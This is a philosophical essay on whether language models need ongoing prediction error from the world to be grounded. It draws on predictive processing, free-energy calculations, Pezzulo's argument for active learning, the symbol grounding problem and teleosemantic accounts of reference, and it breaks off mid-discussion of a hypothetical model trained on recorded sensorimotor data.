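# Whether grounding requires ongoing prediction error from the world

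## Prediction error, generative models and open loops

Predictive processing is a family of theories in neuroscience and the philosophy of mind which hold that the brain perceives, learns and acts by minimising the error in its predictions of sensory input. Developers also use prediction error to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The model predicts the next piece of a text, and an algorithm adjusts it according to how wrong the prediction was. The resemblance weakens after training, because a waking brain keeps receiving sensory input that can contradict its predictions, whereas a language model can write for pages while nothing outside it checks the result.

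Researchers disagree about whether that difference matters. The neuroscientist Giovanni Pezzulo and his colleagues hold that living things ground meaning by acting on their surroundings and predicting what follows, and that generative AI learns in a fundamentally different way. Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) reply in *Predictive Minds* that the difference is less fundamental and may mostly disappear once a model's outputs feed back quickly into its inputs. Judging between these views requires a fairly exact idea of what prediction error is in a brain and in a language model.

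### Perception as prediction

Predictive processing sets out to solve an old problem. Hermann von Helmholtz, the nineteenth-century physiologist, observed that we register only the effects of objects on our nerves and must infer the objects themselves. Wiese and Metzinger (2017), in *Vanilla PP for Philosophers*, describe this as an inverse problem, because the brain has to work back from effects to causes, and the same effect can have many causes. For example, a dark patch on a pavement may be a shadow, a stain or a hole.

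Working forwards from causes to observations is easier. A system with a generative model, meaning a model of how the world produces observations, can guess the cause, derive what it should be sensing, compare that with what it actually senses, and revise the guess. Wiese and Metzinger illustrate this with a teacher who finds a rude note written in blue fountain-pen ink. Three students use such pens, each with a different brand of ink. He asks one of them to write out the same message, compares the inks, and repeats this with the other students until he finds a match. The brain cannot test possible causes one at a time, because a sensation has endless possible causes. Its prediction errors therefore have to indicate in which direction to revise the guess, and by how much.

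Most versions of the theory are hierarchical. In Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard's 1999 model of the cortex, each area sends predictions down to the area below it, and the lower area sends back up only what the prediction missed. *Extended predictive coding framework as variational free-energy minimisation under exponential-family assumption* (2026) summarises the usual division of labour, in which some neurons encode the current estimate of the state of the world and others encode the errors. Low levels track fast, local detail, and high levels track slower regularities. For someone reading this page, the low levels would handle edges and strokes, and the higher ones would handle words and the general direction of the argument. A misprint would produce an error that travels upwards until some level could account for it.

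*Whatever next?* (2013), the article by the philosopher Andy Clark that brought these ideas to a wide audience, calls brains "essentially prediction machines". How well the evidence supports that claim is contested, but the theory describes one way a system could keep track of its surroundings, clearly enough to be used in calculations.

### One update in numbers

A large prediction error is not always a reason to revise a model. Hohwy points out in *The self-evidencing brain* that even a good model will produce large errors if the signal is noisy, and that fitting it closely to the noise would make it worse. The theory therefore weights each error by its precision, the inverse of variance, so that errors from noisier signals count less.

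Take someone about to enter a room that she expects to be at 20 degrees. Give that expectation a precision of 1. A thermometer on the wall reads 24, and its readings have a precision of 3. The prediction error is 4 degrees. The reading holds three of the four units of precision in play, so the estimate moves three quarters of the way towards it:

estimate = 20 + 3/(1 + 3) × (24 − 20) = 23

If the two precisions had been swapped, the same error would have moved the estimate only to 21. If she had known the thermometer was broken, she would have given it a precision of zero, and the estimate would have stayed at 20. The new estimate has a precision of 4, more than either source had alone, so the next reading has less influence. A second reading of 24 would bring the estimate to about 23.4. All of this assumes that the two sources err independently and that she has their precisions right. If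 she overrated a bad thermometer, she would be too confident in a wrong estimate.

A network of simple units can reach the same answer without doing the division. In Bogacz's (2017) *A tutorial on the free-energy framework for modelling perception and learning*, two forces move the estimate, one towards the prior expectation and one towards the sensory evidence, each in proportion to the reliability of its source. At 23 degrees, the prior's downward pull of 1 × 3 balances the reading's upward pull of 3 × 1, so the estimate stops moving. In Bogacz's own example, an animal judges the size of a food item from the intensity of the light it reflects, which grows with the square of the size. The animal expects a size of 3, which would give an intensity of 9, but it registers only 2, so its estimate falls to about 1.6.

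The system must also estimate the precisions, partly from how much past signals have varied and partly from context. Many proponents identify attention with this process. On their view, attending to a signal means raising the precision the brain expects of it, so that its errors have more effect.

### Free energy, and two ways to reduce error

The neuroscientist Karl Friston put this scheme into a more general form. The quantity that his theory has organisms minimise is variational free energy, which is the sum of two things: how improbable the present input is under the system's model, and how far the system's present belief about the causes lies from the best belief that the model allows. *Brain activity and cognition* gives the standard formula, which in slightly simplified notation is:

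F = −ln p(s | m) + D[ q(x) ‖ p(x | s, m) ]

Here s is the sensory input, m the model, and x the hidden causes. The term −ln p(s | m) is called "surprise", a technical name for the negative logarithm of a probability, not the feeling of being startled. D measures the divergence between q(x), the belief the system holds, and p(x | s, m), the belief it should hold by Bayes' rule. D is never negative, so free energy is never smaller than surprise. This bound is useful because computing surprise directly would generally require adding up the probability of the input over every possible cause, which a brain cannot do. Free energy depends only on the input, the model and the current belief, all of which the system has.

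*Predictive Coding* (2021), a review of the theory, shows that when the distributions are bell-shaped, free energy is a sum of squared prediction errors, each multiplied by its precision, plus some terms for the variances. Without those extra terms, the free energy for the room is ½ × [1 × (estimate − 20)² + 3 × (24 − estimate)²]. This equals 24 when the estimate is 20, 8 when it is 24, and 6, the minimum, when it is 23.

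The minimum is 6 and not zero because the visitor expected 20 and read 24, and no revision of her belief can remove that surprise. Only a different reading can lower the minimum. If she opens a window and waits until the thermometer shows 21, her best estimate becomes 20.75 and the minimum drops to about 0.4.

An agent can reduce prediction error by revising its model's estimates to fit the input, or by acting so that the input comes to fit the estimates. Active inference extends the theory to include action. On this account, a movement begins as a prediction of how the body will feel once it has moved, and reflexes then make the prediction true. Wiese and Metzinger explain that the brain must briefly reduce the precision of signals that the arm is still at rest, because otherwise those signals would correct the prediction and the arm would not move. Planning needs a further step, since an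 agent cannot compute an error against observations that have not yet arrived. *Five Fristonian Formulae* (Parr, Pezzulo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the theory scores possible courses of action by their expected free energy, a score that rewards gathering information as well as reaching preferred states.

The visitor compared a predicted reading with an actual one, never her estimate with the temperature itself. Hohwy thinks the same is true of brains in general, and bases his picture of the brain as "self-evidencing" on it. The actual input is therefore very important to the theory, because a generative model can also run without it. *Hybrid Predictive Coding* (2022) says such a model is generative precisely because it can produce data with no external input. Visual imagery may be an example. Rao, Sathish and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI*, cite findings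 that imagining a scene engages the same brain areas as seeing one. This is why perception is described as a "controlled" hallucination, one controlled by the senses.

### A language model in the same terms

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes pretraining, the first and longest stage of the model's training. The developers begin with a network whose weights, the numerical strengths of its connections, are random. They feed it a passage of text, and at each position the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The penalty is the surprisal of the token that actually came next, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave it, measured in bits. The backpropagation algorithm then calculates how to change each weight to make the passage more probable, and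 the process repeats on more text.

Suppose a network reads "she put the kettle on the" and gives "stove" a probability of 0.5 and "hob" 0.25, and the next word is "hob". The surprise is 2 bits. It would have been 1 bit for "stove", and about 10 for a word with a probability of one in a thousand. The loss is the average surprise over a text. This is the surprise term from Friston's formula in different units. The rest of the formula isn't needed during pretraining, because the network outputs a probability for each possible next token and the surprise can be calculated directly from that. Pretraining also involves prediction error in the plain sense, since the signal that backpropagation sends into the network starts out as the difference between the predicted probabilities and the actual outcome, which for "hob" is 0.25 against 1.

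In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, describes this single process as the source of the intelligence that other methods in modern AI mostly use. He proposes that developers compare their models by perplexity, which restates the loss. An average loss of 2 bits is a perplexity of 4, as if the model were choosing evenly among four tokens. Models are improving quickly on this measure. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined the figures OpenAI published for 13 of its models, all scored on the same unseen text from the company's codebase. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that.

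Kulveit and colleagues liken training to perception, with text from the internet as the sensory input. They ask the reader to imagine a life spent overhearing conversations that switch at random, every few minutes, to a different year and different speakers. The listener has no control over what comes next. Training of this kind is similarly passive, because other people selected the data and the network's predictions had no effect on which sentence followed. Developers usually add later stages in which the model produces its own answers and rewards for good answers further adjust the weights.

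Once a conventional model is deployed, its weights stop changing. Hernández-Lobato (2026) explains in *Infinite-Parameter LLMs* that such a model cannot learn from the facts and corrections its users supply, because they go into the prompt, the text the model is working from, and are gone once the request ends. The paper proposes an architecture that would write this material into the weights during a session. Google Research's *The sleep framework* (October 2026) has a similar aim and proposes a "sleep" phase in which a model would absorb new facts. It also starts from the observation that deployed models remain largely static, with knowledge that stops at a fixed date.

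To generate text, the software draws one token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the end of the prompt, and runs the model again on the longer text. In pretraining, if the network favours "1987" and the document has "1989", training adjusts the network to reduce the error, and the next prediction continues from the document's "1989". In generation, the model may produce "1987" and then base its later predictions on text that includes it, with nothing marking it as a guess. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to a person who cannot tell their own actions from outside influences, which psychiatrists call a delusion of control. The comparison is loose, since later training can teach a model to treat its own turns in a conversation differently from the user's, but it correctly reflects that the model's output has become its input.

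### Open and closed loops

A system runs in closed loop when it receives input that depends on the world and can correct its output. Otherwise, it runs in open loop. If a person estimates a room's temperature using a thermometer stuck at 24, the loop is open because the readings don't depend on the temperature. The loop is also open if the thermometer works but the person assigns its readings a precision of zero, because the readings then can't correct the estimate.

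By this definition, a language model that continues its own text is in an open loop, even though its output returns as input, because those tokens would be the same if the world were different. A user who types "no, that bridge closed last year" closes the loop for a moment, provided that the user knows about the bridge and the model takes the remark into account. Kulveit and colleagues count web search and learning from the prompt as minimal loops of this kind. They also describe a much slower kind, in which people publish or act on what a model wrote, and some of the results end up in the text that developers use to train its successor. In 2023, when they were writing, a new generation of models appeared about once a year. Closure is therefore a matter of degree and depends on how quickly and directly feedback from the world arrives.

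The bridge example also shows why correction in training needs to be distinguished from correction in use. Correction in training lasts because it changes a model's weights. Correction in use is new input that changes the model's current output but not its weights. Predictive processing has counterparts to both. In Rao and Ballard's model, the same errors immediately update the estimate of what is out there and gradually change the connections between neurons. Bogacz locates the quick changes in neural activity and the slow ones in the strength of synapses. For example, a person who reads the thermometer learns the temperature of the room and also very slightly adjusts their expectations about rooms in general.

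In today's language models, these two jobs are separate. Training does the slow one and then ends. What remains in use resembles the quick one, but the comparison with brains tends to hide a difference. The standard procedure calculates no loss on the user's remark about the bridge and sends no error signal anywhere. The remark changes the later output because the model conditions on it. A deployed model therefore has no "ongoing prediction error" in the sense of an explicit comparison of predicted with received input, even in conversation with a well-informed user. It often has some in the broader sense that the world can still affect what it says. The broader sense is more useful here because people want to know whether the model can receive a correction when it makes a mistake, regardless of the mechanism.

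### Three questions in one

People who ask whether grounding requires ongoing prediction error from the world may be asking what makes an internal state be about something in the world, what makes a model of the world accurate, or what makes a speaker truthful. The room example can separate these questions. Suppose the thermometer read 24 at nine in the morning, the visitor settled on 23, and she has had no information about the room since. By evening the room has cooled to 17.

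Her estimate is now six degrees out. But it can be wrong about that room only if it is still about that room, so a state can seemingly remain about something after correction stops. Philosophers use "grounding", or more exactly "referential grounding", for the connection that makes an internal state or a word about a particular thing. On one view, a past connection is enough, just as a photograph is still of someone after they die. On another, a state is about the room only as long as the system is ready to revise it when the room changes, so without readings the state would eventually stop being about the room. Whether grounding needs ongoing correction depends on which view is right, and measuring the estimate's accuracy will not settle that.

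The estimate became inaccurate because the room changed. An estimate of the boiling point of water at sea level, made the same morning, would still have been accurate that night. Past correction can suffice when the subject doesn't change, if there was enough of it and it was the right kind, but a changing subject requires new correction about as often as it changes. A system that reasons or writes at length can also introduce new mistakes even when its subject is stable.

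Truthfulness consists in asserting what is true and not asserting what is false. If the visitor is asked about the room that evening, she could say that it is 23 degrees, which is false. With the same stale estimate, she could instead say that it was about 23 at nine, or that she doesn't know what it is now, and neither would be untruthful. So a speaker can be truthful with an out-of-date model of the world and untruthful with an excellent one. She needs some sense of how far to trust her information, and a habit of speaking accordingly. Past correction might instil both. A language model could learn in training that room temperatures drift within hours and that prime ministers change every few years. But it could not learn today's date there, and without the date it cannot tell how old its information is, although it can still say when that information was current.

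## The case that passively trained models are ungrounded

Pretraining is a passive way to learn, and Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues (2024), in *Generating meaning*, argue that generative models learned in this way lack something essential to genuine understanding. Andy Clark and Karl Friston are among the authors, so the argument comes from leading proponents of predictive processing. It runs roughly as follows:

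1. Living things have to act to stay alive, so their generative models must capture and control the sensory consequences of their own actions.
2. By acting, they intervene in the world and constantly put their models to the test.
3. Such testing is essential to the development of genuine understanding.
4. Generative AI systems learn their models passively, without such testing.
5. So these systems do not develop genuine understanding.

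Acting can test a model in a way that watching can't. Suppose a child notices that the hall light is on whenever her father is at home, and wonders whether the light brings him. If she only watches, she will keep seeing the two together. If she switches the light on while he is out and he doesn't appear, she has evidence that it doesn't bring him. Pezzulo, Parr and Friston (2025), in *Shared worlds, shared minds*, argue more generally that agents that choose their own inputs can infer causes, beyond the statistical patterns in data that someone else selected. Text also contains reports of other people's experiments, and studies of passive learning can test how far those reports substitute for doing one's own.

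Most of the premises are empirical. Biologists can check whether animals predict the results of their movements and how often those results surprise them. Whether an AI system learned passively depends on how its developers trained it. Many developers now also train models on the results of the models' own answers and actions, so the fourth premise describes pretraining better than it describes a finished model.

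The claim that testing is essential is harder to classify, because it could be causal or conceptual. The causal claim is that no system will acquire the abilities that go with understanding unless it tests its model by acting. Researchers could refute this by training a system on recorded data alone and finding that it has those abilities. The conceptual claim is that nothing counts as understanding unless it came from such testing, whatever it enables a system to do. A system's performance could not refute this, so defenders of the claim would have to show that this is what understanding is, and that they are not simply reserving the word for things that learn as animals do.

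The word "development" also matters, because a system that needed testing to develop understanding might keep that understanding after the testing stops, as a retired surgeon still understands surgery. If so, the argument concerns how a model came about and does not show that the world must keep correcting it.

Even if the argument is sound, we also can't infer from it how often a language model will assert something false. A printed tide table can be right about every high tide of the year without understanding anything, and a sailor who understands the tides can lie about them.

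### World models first, language second

People also learn a great deal from words. Historians seem to understand the Roman Empire, though nobody alive has tested a model of it by acting on it. Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* that human language rests on world models people acquired by interacting with their surroundings. This version of the case suggests an answer, which is that a historian can understand that a legion crossed a river because she knew about rivers, walking and getting wet before she could read.

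They use "world model" to mean a representation of an environment's hidden states and of how those states change, including in response to action. In their example, someone asks a robot to pass a cup and to be careful because it is fragile. To do this well, the robot needs to know where the cup is, whether it can reach it, what happens when such an object falls, and how the owner will feel if it breaks. A child has handled and broken things before she learns the word "fragile", so she can connect the word to that experience. Engineers often work in the opposite order. For many systems that turn images and instructions into robot movements, they start with a pretrained language model and add vision and action afterwards.

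The account draws on five examples of brain circuits, the most striking of which involves navigation. Place cells in a rat's hippocampus fire when the rat is in a particular spot. Grid cells, in the nearby entorhinal cortex, fire at many spots arranged in a hexagonal lattice. Together they serve as a map, which the brain updates as the animal moves. Grid-cell activity can appear before an animal has any experience of navigating. On this account, much of the wiring therefore forms before that experience, and movement then aligns it with the world.

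The same system seems to handle things other than places. In one experiment, rats held down a lever while a tone changed pitch, and had to let go at a target pitch. Some of their place and grid cells fired at particular pitches. In another, people learned how competent and how popular fictional characters were. When they later drew inferences about these characters, brain scans showed a grid-like signal in the entorhinal cortex. Abstract thought may therefore reuse machinery that evolved for navigation.

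Other circuits represent what an animal could do with the things it sees. As a lion gets closer to a gazelle, for example, they begin to represent the gazelle as within reach. Others regulate the body, or estimate how much there is to learn in a situation and make the animal more or less inclined to explore. When an animal moves, its brain also sends its sensory areas a copy of the motor command or a prediction of the sensations it should produce. These areas use that signal to cancel the sensations the animal caused itself, which leaves mostly signals from outside. The basic language model has no such mechanism, since its own words return to it in the same form as anyone else's.

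This is good evidence that brains build models through action, but weaker evidence that a system must learn in that order. Animals and language models differ in their bodies, ancestry, learning rules and data, so comparing them can't show that learning language first is what makes the difference. The paper also suggests that active and passive learning may converge on similar representations in some domains, such as space.

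### What could matter to a model

The circuits that regulate the body are more important to the argument than the other four, because they are supposed to explain why anything matters to an animal. The brain infers from internal signals that the body is cold or short of water, and acts to correct this, whether by reflex or by something as elaborate as buying an umbrella. According to Pezzulo and colleagues, success and failure are therefore built into an organism from the start, whereas an AI system's goals usually come later and from outside.

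*The Problem of Meaning* (Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese, 2022) identifies meaning with relevance. An organism has to keep rebuilding itself or it will die, so some events are good or bad for it whatever an observer thinks. A bacterium swims towards compounds it can metabolise and away from those that inhibit its metabolism, and the difference between them means something to the bacterium.

They also think that having needs solves an old problem in AI. A system with a great deal of knowledge has to work out which parts of that knowledge are relevant to the present situation without searching through all of it each time. An organism avoids the search because it perceives its surroundings in terms of its needs. Language models complicate this argument because they often find what is relevant to a question among everything they absorbed in training, yet they have no evident needs. A defender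 could answer that the models got their sense of relevance from the people who wrote the text. That may be so, but it would mean that a system can acquire a working sense of relevance second-hand.

Meaning, in the sense of something mattering to a system, is different from reference. Kiverstein and colleagues also separate it from information, which they define as statistical correlation between the states of two systems. The instruments of an abandoned weather station still track the wind, although nothing matters to them. Whether their readings are about the wind depends on which theory of reference is right. So one could accept that nothing matters to a language model and still hold that it refers to Paris when it produces the word "Paris".

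The argument from needs also doesn't restrict meaning to living things. Kiverstein and colleagues discuss robots whose patterns of sensing and moving would sustain themselves, somewhat like habits. They think these patterns could ground values and goals much as metabolism does in an organism. But having something at stake is a different requirement from receiving prediction errors. A drone that corrects its estimated position many times a second receives ongoing prediction error from the world, but on this view, what it detects means nothing to it if it has nothing at stake.

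### Offline thought and the paralysed worm

Pezzulo and colleagues can't accept that grounding requires prediction error at every moment, because people would then lose it whenever they daydreamed, and offline thinking is important in their account. They write that circuits that normally control movement can temporarily detach from action and perception. A person can use the motor system to imagine a movement without making it, or to infer what someone else intends by simulating their movement. While a rat rests, its hippocampus produces sequences of activity that trace routes through other places.

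No sensory input checks such a route while the sequence is running. If the sequence is still grounded, its grounding must come from elsewhere, most likely from the history of the circuit that produced it. One could object that the detachment is only temporary, because the rat will run the maze again and discover any mistakes in its map. On that view, grounding would require occasional correction, which is a much weaker condition than continuous correction.

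The worm *C. elegans*, which has fewer than 400 neurons, seems to need even less. Pezzulo and colleagues draw on a 2015 study in which Saul Kato and his colleagues immobilised a worm in a narrow chamber and recorded 109 of its neurons at once. Although the worm couldn't move, its neural activity kept passing through the patterns that accompany crawling forwards, slowing, reversing and turning in freely moving worms. Pezzulo and colleagues regard this as a minimal grounded model that mainly represents the worm's own repertoire of movements rather than its surroundings.

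They distinguish seven such states using a model they trained partly to tell the states apart, so the separation is not very surprising. *Sensorimotor integration in Caenorhabditis elegans* (Kaplan, Nichols and Zimmer, 2018) reports better evidence. Principal component analysis, which finds the main patterns of variation in data without using labels, shows the same cycle. When experimenters silenced a pair of neurons that helps to drive reversing, freely moving worms froze when they would have reversed. Most of the other neurons involved in reversing still produced the command almost as before, so the activity does not merely reflect the movement. Strong changes in oxygen affected how likely the worms were to enter the reversing state but left the cycle largely unchanged.

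It is less clear how isolated these worms were. Paralysis removes the feedback from movement, but the worm can still sense its surroundings, and Kaplan and colleagues point out that confinement could act as a constant stimulus. They have also seen much more varied neural activity in freely moving worms, and expect the cycle in paralysed worms to be a simple scaffold.

Experiments that compare the same worm moving and paralysed support this caution. Hallinen, Dempsey and colleagues (2021), in *Decoding locomotion from population neural activity in moving C. elegans*, recorded worms as they crawled and paralysed them partway through the recording. Correlations between neurons changed significantly more than they did over similar periods in worms that kept moving. Some neurons whose activity had risen and fallen with that of a key reversing neuron now moved in the opposite direction. Overall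 activity also became more regular and repetitive. Kunert, Proctor and colleagues (2017), in *Spatiotemporal Feedback and Network Structure Drive and Encode Caenorhabditis elegans Locomotion*, used a computer model of the worm's wiring and found that the network needed feedback about the body's posture to sustain its response to an input.

So a nervous system can preserve the broad structure of its model for several minutes without feedback from movement, though the details change. One of the recordings that Kaplan and colleagues discuss lasted 18 minutes.

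The worm also shows how a state might keep its content without current correction. A paralysed worm can produce the pattern for crawling forwards without moving. Researchers recognise the pattern because it accompanies forward crawling in worms that can move. If it is still a command to crawl forwards in the paralysed worm, that is because of its normal role, not anything happening at the time. The cycle seems to be largely preconfigured, so that role may come more from evolution than from anything the individual worm has learned.

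### Which features are essential

Pezzulo and colleagues are more cautious in 2026 about what AI needs. They write that "we do not yet know with confidence" which aspects of how organisms acquire world models are fundamental and which are accidents of evolution. They are also unsure whether mostly passive training will ever reach fundamental limits.

In their 2025 article, Pezzulo and colleagues had already raised the possibility that a system could form good internal representations without agency. A large and varied enough dataset might contain every relevant contingency, in which case it wouldn't matter how the system got the data. But they object that a system that learns only from human records can't experiment, so what people know and have expressed may limit what it can learn. Current language models are a poor test of that prediction because many of them also learn from the results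 of their own attempts.

This uncertainty is a serious problem for the 2024 argument if "essential" was a causal claim, since four of its five authors now allow that passive learning may be enough. It matters less if the claim was conceptual, because a passively trained robot could then do everything we ask of it and still not understand what it is doing. But in that case the robot's performance would not be evidence either way, and the neuroscience would not help much, since it describes how animals come to understand things, not what understanding is. Clark did not co-write either later paper, so they are not a retraction by the whole group.

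### Outputs as actions

Evolution shaped the worm's wiring over many generations. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar slow loop around language models, and conclude that the models' passivity is a matter of degree. A model's outputs are actions in the sense used in active inference, because they change things outside the model. For example, people pick up ideas from a model, and other software takes its output as input. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between having a tangible body and being physically situated, which only requires interacting with some part of the universe, and they consider language models embodied in the second sense.

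According to Kulveit and colleagues, models in 2023 mostly lacked a way to perceive the effects of their actions. An animal usually sees at once what it has done, but little of what a deployed model did was included in the training of the next one. They expected this to change in three ways, each giving tighter feedback than the one before. Developers would train new models on web pages that included the output of old ones, then on conversations with users, and eventually they would update models continuously from users' responses. Kulveit and colleagues add that successive models must be similar enough to identify with one another. Otherwise, a new model that read about the effects of an old one would be learning about another system's actions.

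This is a good reply to anyone who thinks AI systems are passive by nature, but it is less effective against the claim that acting tests a model. An output can change the world without the system having predicted the change, and then the outcome doesn't show whether its model was right.

The kind of feedback also matters. *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*, an earlier blog post with some of the same ideas, adapts Plato's image of people in a cave who see only the shadows of things. A language model trained on text is in a second cave, further from the world, where it can only overhear the people in the first. In the post's hypothetical example, such a model produces a good explanation of a mathematical formula. Many users learn the explanation, it spreads to papers and blogs, and the next training run reinforces the computation that produced it. Prediction error falls because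 the text in the world now looks more like the model's own.

A memorable but mistaken explanation could spread and be reinforced in the same way. The loop would then improve the model's predictions of what people write about the formula without improving its mathematics. The loop can correct the model's errors about the subject only if someone checks the explanation along the way.

### A loop through text

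One could go further and argue that the loop is already closed while a model is in use. A model both reads and adds to its context window, the stretch of text it can take into account at once, and its environment is whatever else adds text there. A user's correction closes the loop for a moment, and a model can also close it by asking a question and using the answer. For example, a model helping someone repair a program may ask which version they have installed, then change its instructions when the user checks and replies "4.2".

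On this view, a model even has something like preferences. Active inference treats an animal's need to stay at 37 degrees as a strong expectation that it will be at that temperature, which the animal then acts to fulfil. A language model also expects some continuations more than others. If an outside process keeps inserting unlikely words, the model may steer back towards more probable text, much as an animal acts to restore its temperature.

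A body's target temperature stays much the same however cold the body gets, and the body dies if it strays too far from that target. A language model's predictions depend on the text so far. After a page of nonsense, a model trained only to predict text may well predict more nonsense and produce it, and nothing happens to the model as a result.

Kiverstein and colleagues give a reason not to infer too much from the existence of a loop between a system and its surroundings. Two pendulums that swing in step influence each other continuously, and the mathematics of active inference can describe each as inferring the state of the other. Kiverstein and colleagues call this "mere" active inference, because it is only a description and the pendulums can't actively change their relation to their surroundings. They contrast it with "adaptive" active inference, in which a system selects actions according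 to the free energy it expects them to produce. A model that asks a well-chosen question does more than a pendulum, because it gets information it would otherwise lack, but it still has no needs that the answer could help meet.

A feedback loop through text can therefore correct a model without providing anything that matters to it. A user who wants working instructions needs only the correction. On Kiverstein and colleagues' account, the version number has meaning for the user, whose program is broken, but not for the model, which is no better or worse off whether or not the repair works.

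## What makes an internal state about the world

Nothing matters to a road sign, and it can refer to Paris only because people put it up and others read it. A language model's word "Paris" might likewise depend on people to refer to the city. Or something inside the model might be about Paris whether or not anyone reads its output.

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised this question about computers in 1990 and called it the symbol grounding problem. Classical AI programs manipulated symbols by rules based only on the symbols' shapes. Harnad compared such a program to someone who knows no Chinese and tries to learn it from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each entry leads only to more characters, never to the things they refer to.

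Most words don't need their own link to the world. *Vector Grounding?* (Harnad, 2023) cites work on the structure of dictionaries which found that someone with a suitable set of about 1,000 words could learn all the rest from definitions. A person who knows horses and donkeys can learn "mule" from one sentence. But the 1,000 words must get their meaning another way, which for Harnad is the ability to recognise and handle the things they stand for.

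Emily Bender and Alexander Koller adapted the problem to language models in 2020. In their story, two English speakers stranded on neighbouring islands telegraph each other through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns in the signals. It then cuts the cable and answers both people itself. It cannot connect any signal with coconuts or trees, so its replies seem to mean something only to the people who read them.

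Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail when someone asked it a practical question, such as how to build a coconut catapult. Language models now often give plausible answers to such questions, so the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière retell the story in a way that the octopus's behaviour may never reveal the switch to the castaways. Their version therefore tests only our intuitions about meaning.

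### Five things called grounding

Coelho Mollo and Millière give their own answer in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, which they first circulated in 2023 and revised before publishing it in 2026. A language model represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and words that people use in similar contexts get similar vectors. This makes the vectors less arbitrary than the symbols of older programs. But similarity between vectors doesn't seem to connect them to things in the world, so Harnad's problem returns.

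The question is whether a model's states have meaning that doesn't depend on an interpreter. This is separate from whether the model understands anything or has a mind, since neurons in the visual cortex can represent edges without knowing what an edge is.

They also found that researchers used the word "grounding" in five ways. Referential grounding connects a representation to the thing it is about, such as the word "Paris" to the city. Sensorimotor grounding connects a representation to sensory and motor representations in the same mind, such as "football" to the movement of kicking and the sound of the ball. Relational grounding connects words to other words, as when someone learns that bachelors are unmarried men. Communicative grounding is what speakers do to make sure they mean the same thing, such as asking each other to rephrase. Epistemic grounding connects words to a store of information,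 such as the medical rules in MYCIN, a 1970s program for diagnosing blood infections.

Coelho Mollo and Millière treat referential grounding as basic because the other four kinds of grounding connect one representation to another. A mental image of a football is also a representation, so tying the word to the image doesn't explain how the image came to be about footballs. They make a partial exception for words like "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in the inferences they allow.

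This argument works against the idea that grounding is a link between words and mental images. It works less well against Harnad's 2023 statement of his view, because the ability to recognise and handle an apple involves the apple itself. Harnad, who says he only skimmed Coelho Mollo and Millière's paper, replies that he meant reference all along. He thinks a sufficiently capable robot could have it and a system limited to words could not. So both sides want a connection to the apple, but Harnad looks for it in what a system can do, while Coelho Mollo and Millière look for it in the system's history.

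### Information and selection

Coelho Mollo and Millière take their account of that history from teleosemantics, a family of theories that explain what a state represents by what the state is for. Philosophers developed these theories for animals. Coelho Mollo and Millière use two conditions from them, one about information and one about selection.

The information condition requires the state to vary with the thing it represents because of some causal connection between them. Smoke carries information about fire, for example. If one field in a thousand is on fire, but half of the fields with smoke are, then seeing smoke raises the probability of fire from 0.001 to 0.5. Carrying information can't be enough for meaning, though. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, as Florin Cojocariu (2026) points out in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, yet nobody thinks they have content. The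 system must also use the information to guide what it does.

A representation must also be able to be wrong. The selection condition makes this possible by requiring that the state exists or persists because it carried the information. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but their function is to pump, because pumping kept earlier animals with hearts alive. Likewise, certain neurons in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges, because responding to edges made such neurons useful. When an optical illusion makes them fire where there is no edge, they fail to perform that function and so misrepresent. Learning can select states within one lifetime, much as evolution does over many. Some theories also require the states to resemble the world in structure, an idea that Alex Kiefer and Jakob Hohwy have developed for predictive processing.

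A language model could meet the information condition through other people. If someone sees a flood and writes about it, and developers train a model on what she wrote, the flood has a small effect on the model's weights. Most people also know about enriched uranium only through other people, and their thoughts are still about uranium.

Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument for selection relies mainly on the training that follows pretraining. If raters choose the more accurate answer in each pair, and developers adjust the model to make such answers more likely, internal states that carry information about the relevant facts will tend to survive because they help produce accurate answers. Success then depends on how things are in the world, not just on which word came next. A model that is only sometimes accurate can still have grounded states, because a state can have a function and sometimes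 fail to perform it.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that pretraining may sometimes be enough, since tracking what a text describes can be more efficient than memorising patterns of words. Imagine a town with ten kinds of weather, where the newspaper has 100 sentences for describing each kind. A network has to predict tomorrow's sentence from today's. If it stored a probability for every pair of sentences, it would need a million numbers. It could instead work out today's weather from the sentence, predict tomorrow's weather, and then choose a sentence to describe it. These steps would take 1,000, 100 and 1,000 numbers, or 2,100 in all, provided that the choice of sentence depends only on the day's weather. Training that rewards good prediction from limited resources should therefore favour a state that tracks the weather. Coelho Mollo and Millière expect this mostly in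 restricted domains such as board games, where strict rules produce the text.

Both conditions concern what happened before the model's training ended, when the flood affected the model and selection gave its states their functions. An untrained network filled with random numbers could, by chance, have exactly the same weights as a fully trained model. It would give the same answers as the trained model, but Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that its states would be about nothing, because no information from the world shaped them and no process selected them.

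Many people will find it hard to believe that two physically identical systems could differ in this way. On this account, live input is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. Connecting the random twin to a camera would not be enough to give its states functions, because something would also have to select among them. Even a little further training could begin to do that.

### A body's data without a body

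Text differs from an animal's experience in two ways that are easily confused. It leaves out most of what a body senses and does, and nothing the learner does affects which sentence comes next. To separate these differences, suppose that engineers recorded everything that reached the senses of several thousand people throughout their lives, along with every command their brains sent to their muscles. The engineers trained a network to predict each next moment of these records, then stopped training it and ran it on a computer with no camera or limbs. This sensorimotor model, or S-model, has a body's data but no live loop of sensing and acting.

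The records would even include experiments, since some of the children would have switched on a hall light to see whether their fathers appeared. The S-model would have learned what followed, but it would never have chosen an experiment itself. It would therefore lack genuine understanding, according to the 2024 argument by Pezzulo and his colleagues.

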